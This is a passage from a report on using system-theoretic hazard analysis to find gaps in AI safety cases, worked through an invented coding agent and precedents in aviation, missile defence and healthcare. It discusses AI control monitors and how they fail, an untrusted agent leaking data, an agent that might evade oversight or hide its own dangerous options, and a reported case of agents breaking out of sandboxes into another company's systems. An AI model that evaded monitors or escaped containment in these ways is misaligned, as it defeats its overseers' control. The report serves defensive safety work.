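| Staff can stop the agent | Were the drills realistic? | What happens if staff do not stop the agent, stop it when nothing is wrong, stop it too late or restart it too soon? |
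| The agent is safe enough to use | Do the two sub-claims establish this? | What could make the stop come after the harm? |

A good argument reviewer could find the gap by asking whether the two sub-claims establish the top claim. Detection and stopping prevent harm only if both happen in time, and the case contains no claim about the total time they take. STPA makes finding this gap less dependent on one person's alertness, because it requires the analyst to ask whether each command could come too late. With either method, someone must still measure how quickly a change takes effect.

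The measurements also show which repairs would work. Stopping the agent takes one minute, so the alert and triage together would have to take less than nine minutes. If the monitor could pause the agent without waiting for triage, the agent would still stop about 31 minutes after making the change. Instant alerts would cut the total to 16 minutes, which is also too long. The simplest repair may be to hold every change for an hour before it takes effect, which would leave 14 minutes to spare.

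Mylius recommends repeating the STPA after adding safeguards, to assess how well they work. Here, holding changes creates a new command, "release the change", and the analyst has to ask the usual four questions about it. The analyst might find that the hold delays an urgent security fix by an hour while attackers exploit the flaw.

### Linking losses to claims

Mylius proposes a pattern for building a safety case from an STPA, adapted from a method that Ahlbrecht and colleagues published in 2024. The right-hand column shows the pattern applied to the coding agent.

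| Level of the pattern | The coding agent |
|---|---|
| Top claim: the system is safe to deploy in a stated setting | The agent is safe enough for engineers to use for six months |
| The system prevents each loss | Customers do not lose access to the company's service |
| The system prevents each hazard that could cause the loss | Live systems do not run harmful changes |
| Particular commands prevent the hazard | Staff stop the agent when it makes a harmful change |
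| Each command could be unsafe in certain ways | Staff stop the agent after the change has taken effect |
| Loss scenarios could lead to each unsafe command | The alert and triage take 45 minutes |
| Evidence shows that safeguards are in place | Records show that the system holds every change for an hour and that staff respond within that time |

The original safety case in the example includes claims about the monitor and the stop command, but none about how the command could be unsafe. Writers who followed the pattern would have had to fill in that row, and would probably have noticed the timing problem.

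Mylius presents the pattern only as a way of writing a case, but a checker can also work through it in reverse, a use that is this report's synthesis. The checker takes a loss scenario from the independent analysis, identifies the command, hazard and loss it belongs to, and looks for each of them in the finished case. If the case covers the loss and the hazard but not the late command, the gap is narrow, and the company may be able to repair one branch of the argument. If the case does not mention the loss, a whole branch is missing, and that branch may contain many other scenarios.

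Some safety cases do not have these levels. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is an argument about the model's abilities. With such a case, the checker has to ask which claim, if any, would rule out the scenario. No claim about the model's stealth, for instance, would rule out an employee giving an agent too much access by mistake.

### Twenty loss scenarios

Suppose the checker's full list for the invented coding agent has 20 loss scenarios. The original safety case has a suitable claim with adequate evidence for 11 of them, and the other nine are mismatches.

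| Kind of gap | Loss scenario | What the safety case contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks evidence | Staff stop the agent after a harmful change has taken effect | Claims about detection and stopping, but no total time |
| Lacks evidence | Nobody answers an alert at night | A claim that staff are always on call, supported by drills in office hours |
| Lacks evidence | The monitor crashes and nobody notices | A claim that the monitor runs continuously, supported by one week of logs |
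| Lacks evidence | The agent reveals confidential data from an earlier task | A claim that it starts each task with an empty memory, supported by a log of orders to clear it |
| False assumption | The agent sends code to an outside website | An assumption that the network has no internet connection, although one server downloads updates |
| False assumption | An untrained contractor gives the agent a dangerous task | An assumption that only trained engineers can log in, although contractors share an account |
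| Failed handover | The agent uses a password it finds in a file | A note that the security department covers passwords, although that department's case covers only human staff |
| Absent | The agent copies customers' medical records into a report that every employee can open | Nothing |
| Absent | Staff stop the agent halfway through a change and leave a database unusable | Nothing |

The checker finds the broken database by asking whether the stop command could be dangerous when staff give it. Someone reviewing the claim that staff can stop the agent would be less likely to ask this, because a faster stop looks better for that claim. The checker finds the password problem only by opening the security department's safety case.

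The two missing risks may differ in importance. If the company can restore the database from a backup within minutes, it could reasonably decide the scenario is too minor to count as a coverage gap. It has no similar remedy once employees have read the medical records.

The four scenarios that lack evidence also need different responses. If a night-time drill shows that staff do answer alerts, the company only has to add the result to the safety case. For the late stop, the company has to change the system rather than gather more evidence, because measurements already show that staff cannot prevent the harm.

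### Why 11 of 20 is not a probability of safety

A manager who saw these results might report that the agent has a 55% chance of being safe. That doesn't follow, because the count gives every scenario the same weight, whatever its likelihood or severity. Suppose for simplicity that the 11 supported scenarios can never happen and that the other nine are independent of one another. If each of the nine has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one happens is:

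1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.09

If each has a 30% chance, the result is very different:

1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96

The count is 11 of 20 in both cases, but the chance of a loss is about 9% in one and 96% in the other.

The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. A company that wanted a better score could split one supported scenario into five and report 15 of 24, or about 63%, without changing the agent. And the score leaves out any dangers the analyst missed.

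Even 19 of 20 scenarios could be a bad result, because the top claim has to hold in every significant scenario. The agent would not be safe if the remaining one regularly brought down the company's live systems.

Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards in their analysis because ranking would require data on how often incidents happen and models of their consequences, which AI developers have not made public. They say estimates from the public record alone would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding", and leave the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident history. The nine mismatches for the coding agent are most useful as a list of work to do.

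### Who should make the check

Someone who did not write the safety case should check it, because its authors may overlook the same danger twice. But a complete outsider may not understand the system well enough to analyse it. The eCFR requires the team analysing a chemical process to have expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience of that process, and one must know the hazard analysis method. The rule does not require any member to be independent of the plant.

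DeepMind's six outside reviewers were more independent but knew less about the system, which they had to reconstruct from public documents. Their expertise covered safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation. A coverage check needs both independence and knowledge of the system. An outsider who knows STPA could lead it and decide which scenarios stay on the list, while the engineers and operators who work with the agent explain what it can do and correct the diagram. The company's managers should not be able to remove a scenario, though they can add a written objection to it. This division of work combines the two precedents.

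The checkers should also work separately before they meet, as DeepMind's outside reviewers did. A discussion afterwards is still useful, because one checker's scenario may help another think of a new one.

Language models could do some of the work. Mylius thinks STPA suits them because it divides the analysis into small, clearly defined tasks whose results people can check. He also cites Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that using language models to generate safety arguments should be considered experimental until further research shows that it is valid. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose loss scenarios and a separate instance group them into types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. If a company used a model to draw up its original list of hazards, a checker who uses the same model may miss the same hazards. Relying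 on the agent being checked would be worse, since a misaligned agent might leave out its own most dangerous options.

### What the checker needs to see

In the invented example, an outsider with only the safety case would know that staff can stop the agent within a minute, but not how long alerts and triage take or how long a change takes to come into effect. The outsider could therefore ask whether staff might stop the agent too late, but couldn't answer the question.

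US federal regulations (eCFR) require a chemical company to compile written information about its chemicals, technology and equipment before starting its hazard analysis. For an AI system, DeepMind's outside reviewers want the developer to supply a model of the system, a description of the setting in which people will use it, and its own hazard documents. In a coverage check, the checker should open those hazard documents only after completing the independent analysis.

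Some of this information is sensitive. An attacker who knew the usual time between an alert and a response, for instance, would know how long they had to act. Carlucci and colleagues propose two levels of access. The public would see combined or redacted figures, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would see the full operational data in confidence. DeepMind's outside reviewers want a developer that withholds evidence to at least say that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument, which would let readers distinguish unsupported claims from those with confidential support.

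### When to repeat the check

Chemical engineers repeat their hazard analyses at regular intervals, which they call revalidation. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a qualified team to update and revalidate each analysis at least every five years to match the current process. Companies could phase in their first analyses, but they had to set an order of priority, complete at least a quarter by May 1994 and finish them all by May 1997. An AI company with many safety cases could similarly stagger its first coverage checks, starting with its most dangerous systems.

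The American rule applies to the hazard analysis, while *Review of safety reports*, a British regulation for sites where a major accident could happen, applies to the operator's safety report. The operator must review this report at least every five years, or sooner after a major accident, when new facts or near misses justify it, or when people learn more about how to assess hazards. The operator must also review it before making any modification that could significantly affect the danger, and send the authority any revision before the modification goes ahead. A coverage check depends on both the hazard analysis and the safety case, so a significant change to either is a reason to repeat it.

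For AI systems, five years is much too long. Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, and the invented company's safety case covers only six months of use. Changes to the system are a better guide to when the analysis needs repeating than a fixed schedule. The American rule's procedure for assessing plant changes in advance exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump with the same specification. A new version of an AI model should not get this exemption, even if it does the same job. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an upgrade can suddenly change an agent's behaviour while the monitor's settings still suit the old model.

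Controls can also weaken so gradually that no single change prompts a new check. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permissions can accumulate over months while the amount of code outgrows what reviewers can handle. They suggest tracking figures such as the number and age of exceptions and the time from alert to intervention. Suppose the invented company now holds each change for an hour. If triage gradually slows from 15 minutes to 30, the agent will stop after 61 minutes, and the hold will be too short.

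Incidents at other companies matter too. If an AI agent escapes an isolated environment at one company, any developer whose safety case relies on similar isolation has a reason to recheck that assumption.

A company then has to decide how much of the analysis to repeat. *How to effectively revalidate PHAs* (process hazard analyses) describes three options for chemical plants. Engineers can redo the analysis from scratch, fix its deficiencies and add recent changes, or only add the changes. The last option works only if the original analysis was good. *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs* (2020) warns that revalidation can turn into "blind agreement" with the previous analysis, especially when managers expect it to be much faster. It also says that a good revalidation can't fix a bad analysis.

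The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023) has engineers judge the old analysis before they choose how to revalidate it. They check, among other things, whether it left hazards undocumented, and then look at what has happened since, including incidents, maintenance records and changes in the organisation. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, which runs the center, wanted this edition to help engineers find elements that earlier analyses missed or undervalued, such as human factors and security.

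An AI company could follow the same approach. If it gives an agent another tool, the checker can update the control structure and examine the commands that involve the tool. A new model or a long list of small changes calls for a fresh analysis, preferably by people who did not do the last one. An occasional fresh analysis also makes sense even when little seems to have changed, because an update carries forward anything the first analysis missed.

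DeepMind's outside reviewers recommend that developers state how long a safety case will remain valid and justify the period. They also want developers to explain what observed behaviour would make the case invalid, because developers are trying to give their models many of the abilities that would undermine a case like DeepMind's. The invented company could likewise state that its case lapses if its staff ever take more than an hour to stop the agent.

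## Whether a hazard analysis finds risks that safety cases missed

Several steps of the coverage check are a synthesis, so the evidence for it comes from studies of similar checks. The closest precedent is in air traffic control, where researchers applied STPA to a flying procedure that already had an official safety assessment.

### The In-Trail Procedure

Over the oceans, controllers keep aircraft a standard minimum distance apart. A crew that wants to climb to a more efficient altitude often has to wait because another aircraft is flying in between. The In-Trail Procedure lets the crew climb or descend past that aircraft with a smaller gap than usual. The crew use onboard equipment to check that the other aircraft is far enough away and that they are not closing on it too quickly, then ask for clearance. The controller checks the two aircraft's tracks, their difference in speed and the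 rest of the traffic, but not the distance between them. The crew check the criteria again before climbing.

RTCA, an American organisation that writes aviation standards, published the official assessment, DO-312, in June 2008. It consists of safety requirements and the analysis behind them, so it serves much the same purpose as a safety case. Fleming, Spencer and colleagues chose the In-Trail Procedure for their NASA report, *Safety Assurance in NextGen* (2012), because DO-312 was already complete. They criticised its method, carried out their own STPA and compared the results.

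DO-312 examined how each step of the procedure could go wrong and identified six "operational hazards". It set three aside as having no effect on safety. One of these was that a crew might reject a clearance that did not meet the criteria, which is what a crew should do. Most of the remaining analysis covers two hazards: a crew carries out a manoeuvre that does not meet the criteria, or carries out a permitted one incorrectly.

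Fleming and colleagues list five situations that meet DO-312's definition of an operational hazard but are missing from its analysis. The right-hand column shows how their STPA treats each one.

| Situation missing from DO-312 | Treatment in the STPA |
|---|---|
| The crew start the manoeuvre before the controller has answered | Unsafe, because it comes too soon |
| The controller refuses and the crew go ahead anyway | Unsafe, because nobody has approved it |
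| The crew do not recheck the criteria before starting | Unsafe if the criteria are not met |
| Somebody evaluates the criteria wrongly | A possible cause of an unsafe manoeuvre |
| The crew accept a clearance but do not use it | Not hazardous |

The first two situations look like real omissions, since two aircraft could come too close in either. But DO-312 may have left climbing without clearance to the general rules of air traffic control, on the grounds that it is dangerous on any route. If so, a checker would have to read those rules to find out whether they cover it. The last situation is a poor example of a gap, because the STPA itself counts it as safe when the crew does not carry out the manoeuvre.

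It is also doubtful how much credit STPA deserves for finding the five situations. Fleming and colleagues present them in their critique of DO-312, before they describe their own analysis. They noticed that DO-312 builds its hazards from five conditions, such as whether the controller approved the request and whether the crew carried out the manoeuvre. Each condition can take three values, which gives 243 combinations. Many are harmless or impossible, but the researchers could look for dangerous ones that matched none of the six hazards. A careful reviewer of the argument could have done this systematic search with DO-312 alone.

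Tracing DO-312's reasoning from one page to the next, they found other gaps where, as with the Nimrod, a danger had been written down but not followed up. DO-312 derives one of its hazards from the possibility that an alarm from the collision-avoidance system could make a crew break off a climb. But the fault tree for that hazard omits the alarm and contains only two causes, a technical failure and a crew's misuse of traffic information. DO-312 also notes that a crew might fail to recheck the criteria, but leaves this out of the analysis of every hazard.

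STPA seems to have added most on dangers that DO-312 already covered. Both analyses include the case of a controller who approves a climb when the two aircraft are too close together. DO-312 assumes that this happens "very rarely", defined as less than 0.01% of occasions. Experts chose a term like this for each kind of human error, and analysts converted the terms into percentages. For communication errors, the part of DO-312 that Fleming and colleagues compare gives one cause, the corruption of data sent between aircraft and controller.

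The STPA adds several human causes. A pilot or controller might confuse two sources of information, mix up an old communication protocol with a new one, misspeak or write a figure down wrongly. The researchers derived requirements from these causes, for example that everyone must use the same channel once a crew has made a request, and that the protocol must define when an exchange is complete. An engineer can act on these requirements, but not on an assumption that controllers will very rarely make a mistake. In a coverage check, controller error would count as a risk that was named without adequate evidence that it was under control.

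DO-312's figures for recovery have a similar weakness. DO-312 gives a crew an 80% chance of seeing and avoiding a nearby aircraft after an interrupted climb, whatever the reason for the interruption. Fleming and colleagues call such numbers arbitrary and point out that the reason might affect what the crew can see. For instance, a storm that makes a crew abandon a climb would also make other aircraft harder to spot.

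The comparison has several limits. Leveson, who developed STPA, is one of the four researchers. They analyzed only one hazard in detail, the loss of minimum separation between aircraft, and ran out of time to complete their specification. They conclude that STPA captures both the failures that fault trees and event trees identify and other causes, which is hard to establish from an incomplete analysis of one hazard. A reverse match, looking for each DO-312 cause in the STPA, would have tested that conclusion. Leveson, Fleming and colleagues (2012) describe the result more modestly in the abstract of *Safety Assessment of Complex, Software-Intensive Systems*, which refers to "some additional safety requirements" beyond those in DO-312.

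### Missile defence and Google's pilot

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA on a much larger system several years earlier. The agency was joining radars, ships, command centres and interceptor missiles into a single defence against ballistic missiles. Separate programmes, each with its own safety work, had developed many of these parts, but connecting them created new dangers. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the agency assessed the remaining risk. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for an engineering company.

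The assessors had to learn a mature system from its documents, much as a coverage checker would. They drew the control structure mainly from interface specifications and user manuals, then used a worksheet to ask STPA's four questions about every command. They treated each answer as a hypothesis. In a second stage, they searched the requirements, designs and test records to find out whether the system could behave that way and whether an existing safeguard dealt with it.

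The paper illustrates the two stages with a fictional interceptor system whose main hazard is an accidental launch. One command prepares a launch station to accept firing instructions. If nobody sends it, no missile takes off, so the analysts drop that possibility. Sending it by mistake makes an accidental launch easier, so they investigate further. They find that operators sometimes connect the station to a simulator for tests, and that the control software registers a moment late that a live missile has replaced the simulator. A command meant for a test could therefore reach a live station even though every component works as designed.

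According to Pereira and colleagues, the real assessment gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, and the agency used the results to plan safeguards. Their account is good evidence that people can carry out this kind of analysis on a very large system late in its development. However, they do not report any of the assessors' actual findings or say how many there were, so their account shows little about how much an earlier safety effort had missed.

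The assessors also began with the hazards in the system's existing logs. They were supposed to review the list for completeness, but under this method new hazards are not expected to turn up so late. The approach is well suited to finding new causes of an accidental launch, but less suited to finding a hazard that nobody had logged.

Google's pilot offers a different measure of success, the number of real incidents that the analysis could have prevented. According to Mylius, the two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in a service. He quotes Google's claim that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if engineers had done it at the start. This estimate depends on a judgement about what Google's engineers would have noticed and fixed years earlier, and hindsight tends to make the causes of an incident seem obvious. The pilot also concerned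 the reliability of a service, and Mylius does not mention the engineers comparing their results with any safety case.

Google has kept using the method. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, the abstract of a talk to other reliability engineers, Klein (2025) says that STPA caught critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. The abstract gives no figures, and speakers have a reason to pick their best example to attract an audience.

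### Mylius' demonstration on a safety case sketch

Mylius' demonstration is the nearest AI equivalent to the In-Trail comparison. He started from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025). The sketch concerns a company that lets an AI agent it does not fully trust help with internal research while people and software supervise it.

Mylius lists 14 entities, among them the agent, its user, the team that maintains the safeguards, a human auditor and the internet. He analyses one of his six losses, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and one of his 18 assumed hazards, which could lead to that loss. He develops loss scenarios for four of the unsafe control actions he finds. He chose these four to show a variety of causes and does not claim they are the most serious.

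One of them is the scenario in which the team in charge of the safeguards detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown so that the company can finish important research. Mylius identifies four causes:

- The company's goal of fast research conflicts with its security rules.
- The team believes that it can safely let the agent finish the task under closer monitoring.
- Security staff do not have the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist.
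- The people who decide underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent keeps working and the data leaks. The decision also sets a precedent that the next team can cite when it wants to override the procedure.

The scenario is useful because each cause calls for different evidence. The company could show in writing that security staff may order a shutdown without anyone's consent. It could hold a drill in which a research manager objects, and record what happens. It could ask the team in advance what it would do after detecting an attempt, which would reveal a mistaken belief in closer monitoring. Testing the agent or the shutdown software would provide none of this evidence.

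It is less clear that the scenario exposes a failing in the original sketch. Korbak and colleagues meant the sketch to illustrate a kind of argument, not to be exhaustive, and a complete safety case would presumably have said more about the company's staff. Mylius acknowledges this. He says that his analysis made explicit several factors that a safety case should address, but he does not go through the sketch claim by claim to record which of them it covers. His demonstration therefore provides good examples but does not show how many gaps the sketch has.

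Nobody gave the same sketch to an ordinary workshop either. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is plausible for some technical interactions but harder to argue for commercial pressure, which an experienced manager might have raised early in a workshop. STPA may contribute by tying that pressure to a particular command, so that somebody has to say who can give the order and who can block it.

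His control structure also comes from the published sketch, so it leaves out anything Korbak and colleagues did not describe. He notes that a real deployment would have more safeguards and recommends a trial on a real system, using information from its developers.

### Three methods applied to a typical developer

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues studied a more realistic case, a typical AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They looked for ways staff could lose control of an internal coding agent despite the usual safeguards. They applied STECA, STPA and FRAM, and each method produced a different kind of finding.

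STECA produced about 50 items, each a place where the public documents left a control incomplete or inconsistent. The documents say a good deal about access controls, sandboxes, monitoring and code review. Many of the items in this area ask whether a control is adequate, for example whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code that changes. The documents say much less about who is in charge. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for these four duties:

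- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

They give particular weight to the assessments and quarterly summaries because California law requires both. An outsider should therefore be able to check that someone is responsible.

The documents describe sandboxes, access controls, lists of permitted commands and automated tests for risky code changes, but do not identify who writes the rules for any of them, such as which actions a sandbox blocks. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so if the rules became slightly looser every month, each change could look reasonable and no reviewer would be responsible for noticing the cumulative effect.

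These items are questions more than findings of danger, since a developer may have assigned all these duties without publicly naming who is responsible. An insider could probably settle many of them by naming a person. The questions nobody could answer would deserve the most attention, since they would be failed handovers that a reader of a single safety case cannot see.

STPA identified six losses and eight hazards. The paper discusses one hazard in detail, that the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities. The late command to stop an agent can lead to this hazard, and it resembles the timing problem in the invented coding-agent case. As in the missile defence example, no component has to fail. Staff could identify the problem correctly but stop the agent too late to help.

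Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to look for ways in which ordinary use could weaken sound controls. They kept four patterns, including the sudden mismatch that can follow a model upgrade and gradual drift over several months. In gradual drift, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have caught nothing, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. These changes are correlated because the same pressures for productivity and fewer false alarms cause them.

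Some invented figures show why the correlation matters. Suppose that a monitor and a human reviewer each catch 90% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If drift has led the safeguards to miss the same changes, the share is 0.1, which is ten times as large. A safety case could accurately report the 90% figure for each safeguard in both situations.

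The remaining two patterns concern how people judge the agent's work. A reviewer usually receives the code with the agent's explanation of its purpose, which sets the reviewer's expectations. Even a careful reviewer may then confirm that purpose instead of judging the code independently. Over time, the agent's own code, tests and documentation also become part of what reviewers and automated checks treat as normal. If the agent has a systematic bias, the standard used to detect that bias may gradually come to include it.

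The two dangers that Carlucci and colleagues dropped from their analysis were also FRAM patterns. To their credit, they reported both, showing that the method produces false leads. But they could test the four patterns they kept only against the same assumed safeguards. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and they had to use published descriptions instead. The method also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately tried to avoid oversight.

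The authors expected the lack of public information to be a serious obstacle, but it mattered less than they feared. This is encouraging for outside checkers, who could at least bring a company specific questions. The authors acknowledge, though, that without operational data they could not confirm that any of the hazards or patterns occurs in practice.

### A list of causes for loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. (STPA is based on STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents.) They went through the parts of a simple control loop, in which people direct a system that contains AI, and asked how features of AI could make each part fail. They produced a table of prompts that analysts can use when working out loss scenarios.

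Several of the causes involve people who know what they should do but fail to do it. Staff may know they should take an AI system offline but leave it running because the company's revenue or a critical service depends on it. Managers who have staked money and reputation on the system may be slow to admit that it has a problem. A company or government may also relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, mistaking luck for proof that the safeguard was unnecessary. Other causes involve mistaken beliefs about an AI system's abilities. Staff who underestimate them may rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system, and staff who overestimate them may give the system work it cannot do.

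Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat conversations for bomb threats. They found the framework straightforward to apply and many of the prompts relevant. Because they wrote both the prompts and the example, the exercise demonstrates how to use the table but gives little evidence about whether it would reveal anything new to the agency. They analysed one simple type of control system during its operation, and left systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later work.

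The three AI studies agree noticeably. Mylius' delayed shutdown has much in common with the dependence that Barrett and colleagues describe. All three papers, including the one by Carlucci and colleagues, include people who act too slowly, and the relaxed safeguards resemble gradual drift. This agreement would be stronger evidence that these causes deserve attention if the teams had been more independent. Sean Fillingham is an author of both later papers, Mylius is thanked in both for his advice, and all three teams used STPA, so they could easily share a blind spot.

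### The Hugging Face break-in in hindsight

An incident that happened after the analyses were complete is a fairer test, because the analysts could not have fitted their lists to it. All three AI studies predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. ITHome reported OpenAI's conclusions and repairs, which roughly show what the company thought had gone wrong.

| Failure on the analysts' lists | OpenAI's conclusion or repair | Strength of the match |
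|---|---|---|
| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities (Carlucci and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues) | It could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain capable models | Close |
| People intervene too late (all three studies) | A new control lets staff stop a model's further output within 35 seconds | Suggestive |
| Nobody clearly owns the rules that a sandbox enforces (Carlucci and colleagues) | It rebuilt its research systems and cut training environments off from the live internet | Unclear |
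| Commercial pressure or dependence delays a shutdown (Mylius, Barrett and colleagues) | None of these repairs | None |

The first match is the best because OpenAI's own conclusion is close to the analysts' wording. If a safety case had assumed the sandbox was sufficient, that assumption would have been false. An analyst who asked whether the safeguards still suited the model would have had a reason to challenge it, but would still have needed technical tests to show that the sandbox was too weak.

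The faster stop is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have installed it because staff had reacted too slowly in July, or simply as a precaution while it was rebuilding its systems. What a company decides to improve may differ from what caused the incident. We can infer even less about ownership from the rebuilt systems, because new rules do not show who was responsible for the old ones. The repairs are no evidence either way about commercial pressure. A company is also less likely to announce that its managers overruled its security staff than that it has installed a faster stop.

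"Safeguards were too weak" and "people acted too late" are broad categories that would fit a large share of all security incidents, so two matches out of four are not much of a success. A more demanding test would be whether an analyst could have named the particular route into Hugging Face, or at least the part of the system where it began. None of the three studies analysed OpenAI's actual systems, so they could hardly have passed that test. The break-in also involved more than one agent, and Barrett and colleagues had expressly excluded multi-agent systems.

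In a better version of this test, someone who had not read the three studies would write down the incident's causes from the investigators' account, including any missing feedback and late decisions. A second person would then match those causes to the lists and count the causes that appear on none of them, since these would show where the method needs to improve.

### Blinding, severity and confirmation

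The new findings in all of these studies may not be due to STPA, because capable people who spend weeks examining a system that others have already assessed will probably find something new whatever method they use. DeepMind's outside reviewers, for example, used brainstorming to identify dangers missing from its safety case. In the In-Trail comparison, the second team also knew what the first had written, so it could concentrate on the weak points.

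A developer could test whether STPA finds missed risks because of its method or only because someone reviewed the system again. It would give two teams the same documents and the same number of hours, without showing either team the safety case. One team would use STPA and the other would hold a conventional expert workshop. Someone would then merge the two lists of risks, rewrite the entries in a uniform style and remove any sign of their origin. Engineers who know the system would judge which risks were real, which were severe and which the safety case already covered. None of the studies above ran this comparison.

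The existing studies give a company some reason to check its safety case, since finding a new danger helps whether it was found because of STPA or because new people looked. But there is almost no evidence to help a company choose between five months of STPA and a second two-day workshop.

Judging severity is just as important as the blinding. Suppose that in such a trial the STPA team reported 40 new dangers and the workshop ten, but the engineers judged only two of the 40 to be severe and five of the ten. The workshop's list would then be more useful, and much quicker to read. The published studies do not allow this comparison. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave their findings unranked, Mylius picked his four for variety, and Fleming and colleagues present their five missing situations as a plain list. The 50 items from STECA could include both a missing name on an organisation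 chart and the absence of anyone able to halt a dangerous model, and each would count as one item.

Someone also has to confirm that the dangers exist. The missile defence assessors routinely did this by checking each hypothesis against the design documents. The AI studies stopped before that stage because Mylius worked from a sketch, Barrett and colleagues from an imaginary agency, and Carlucci and colleagues from public documents. Their findings are therefore comparable to the unchecked hypotheses in the first half of a missile defence worksheet. Some would probably prove unrealistic in a given company, as one of the two discarded FRAM patterns did under the assumed safeguards.

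Another reason for caution is that supporters of STPA ran the studies. Leveson developed it, Mylius advocates it for AI, and Google's engineers had chosen to adopt it. Their examples can still be correct, and a reader can check the In-Trail omissions against DO-312. But people who try a method and find nothing new have less reason to write a paper about it, so STPA is probably less productive than the published studies suggest.

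The small pilot that Mylius recommends would provide some of the missing evidence if an AI company ran it and published the results. They would be more useful if they included false leads and hours spent as well as new dangers. If one person spent 300 hours on 60 loss scenarios, and engineers confirmed that six of them were possible and missing from the safety case, each real gap would have taken an average of 50 hours to find. A manager could compare that figure with the hours needed for another workshop or another month of testing.

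## Whether a hazard analysis can itself be shown to be complete

The pilot that Mylius recommends could show how much work it takes to find each gap in a safety case, but not how many gaps the analysts missed, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check their findings against. Researchers have therefore tested hazard analyses indirectly, by comparing them with one another and with records of things that went wrong.

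### Finishing every step of the method

A colleague can check an STPA for unanswered questions and query any answer of "not applicable". Mylius answers "not applicable" to the question of whether an order to reset an agent's memory could last for the wrong length of time, and a reader who disagrees can see where he made that judgement.

This check covers only the commands in the diagram. If the analyst forgot that a cloud provider can restart the company's servers, the table will have no row for that command, and so no blank cell to show that it is missing.

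The last stage of STPA also has no clear stopping point, because several loss scenarios can lead to the same unsafe control action and the method does not specify how many the analyst should find. For the memory reset, Mylius works out one, in which a software bug leaves some of the memory in place. The reset could also fail because an engineer had switched it off during a test, or because the agent had saved notes in a file that the reset does not touch. The table of unsafe control actions looks equally complete whether the analyst has thought of one of these causes or all three. Mylius mentions a more structured way of developing loss scenarios, presented by John Thomas in 2024. More prompts should help, but the analyst still has to think of an answer to each.

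### Boundary, losses and level of detail

Analysts make several choices at the start that limit what they can find, including where to draw the system's boundary. Mylius puts the AI company inside the system and the internet outside it, and covers only the period when the agent is in use. A red team tests the safeguards beforehand with simulated attacks, and his analysis takes this work as given. If the attacks were too weak, the safeguards would look better than they are, and questions about commands in the deployed system might never reveal the problem.

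The choice of losses matters just as much. Carlucci and colleagues list losses to the AI developer. They treat loss of life, or of human control over critical infrastructure, as losses to society, a separate, higher-level stakeholder. They argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That is a sensible reason, and they state it openly. But a company that checked its safety case only against losses to itself could find nothing missing even if no one had examined the danger to the public.

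Analysts also have to decide how much detail to include. Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure with only three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the AI agent. They left out most of monitoring, code review and incident response because a full model would have been too dense for their purpose. In a diagram like this, "staff stop the agent" is a single command, and the analyst asks four questions about it. In practice, a monitor might alert an engineer on call, who asks a manager, who instructs the security team, who stops the agent. Drawing those four steps separately would give the analyst 16 questions and four places to look for a delay. Each step could be divided further, so the analyst has to stop somewhere.

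### Two workshops on one clinic

The effect of these choices is clearest in healthcare, where researchers have had different groups analyse the same service. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through a process and ask what would happen if each step went wrong. The other used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare.

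Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. The SWIFT workshop took two hours and the HFMEA workshop took six.

| | SWIFT group | HFMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| The other group also found them | 17 | 16 |
| The other group partly found them | 11 | 14 |
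| The other group did not find them | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of shared risks differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had recorded as a single item.

The groups disagreed about serious risks as well as minor ones. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it also marked for further analysis. The SWIFT group found none of the 12 in full and only five in part. The risks it missed included writing down the wrong dose and losing track of patients who do not attend. Yet nine of the ten participants said their own workshop identified the most serious hazards. A team's confidence in its list is therefore poor evidence that the list is complete.

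The groups differed in people, method and time, so the study cannot show which of these caused the disagreement. But at least one list was incomplete, because two complete lists would have matched.

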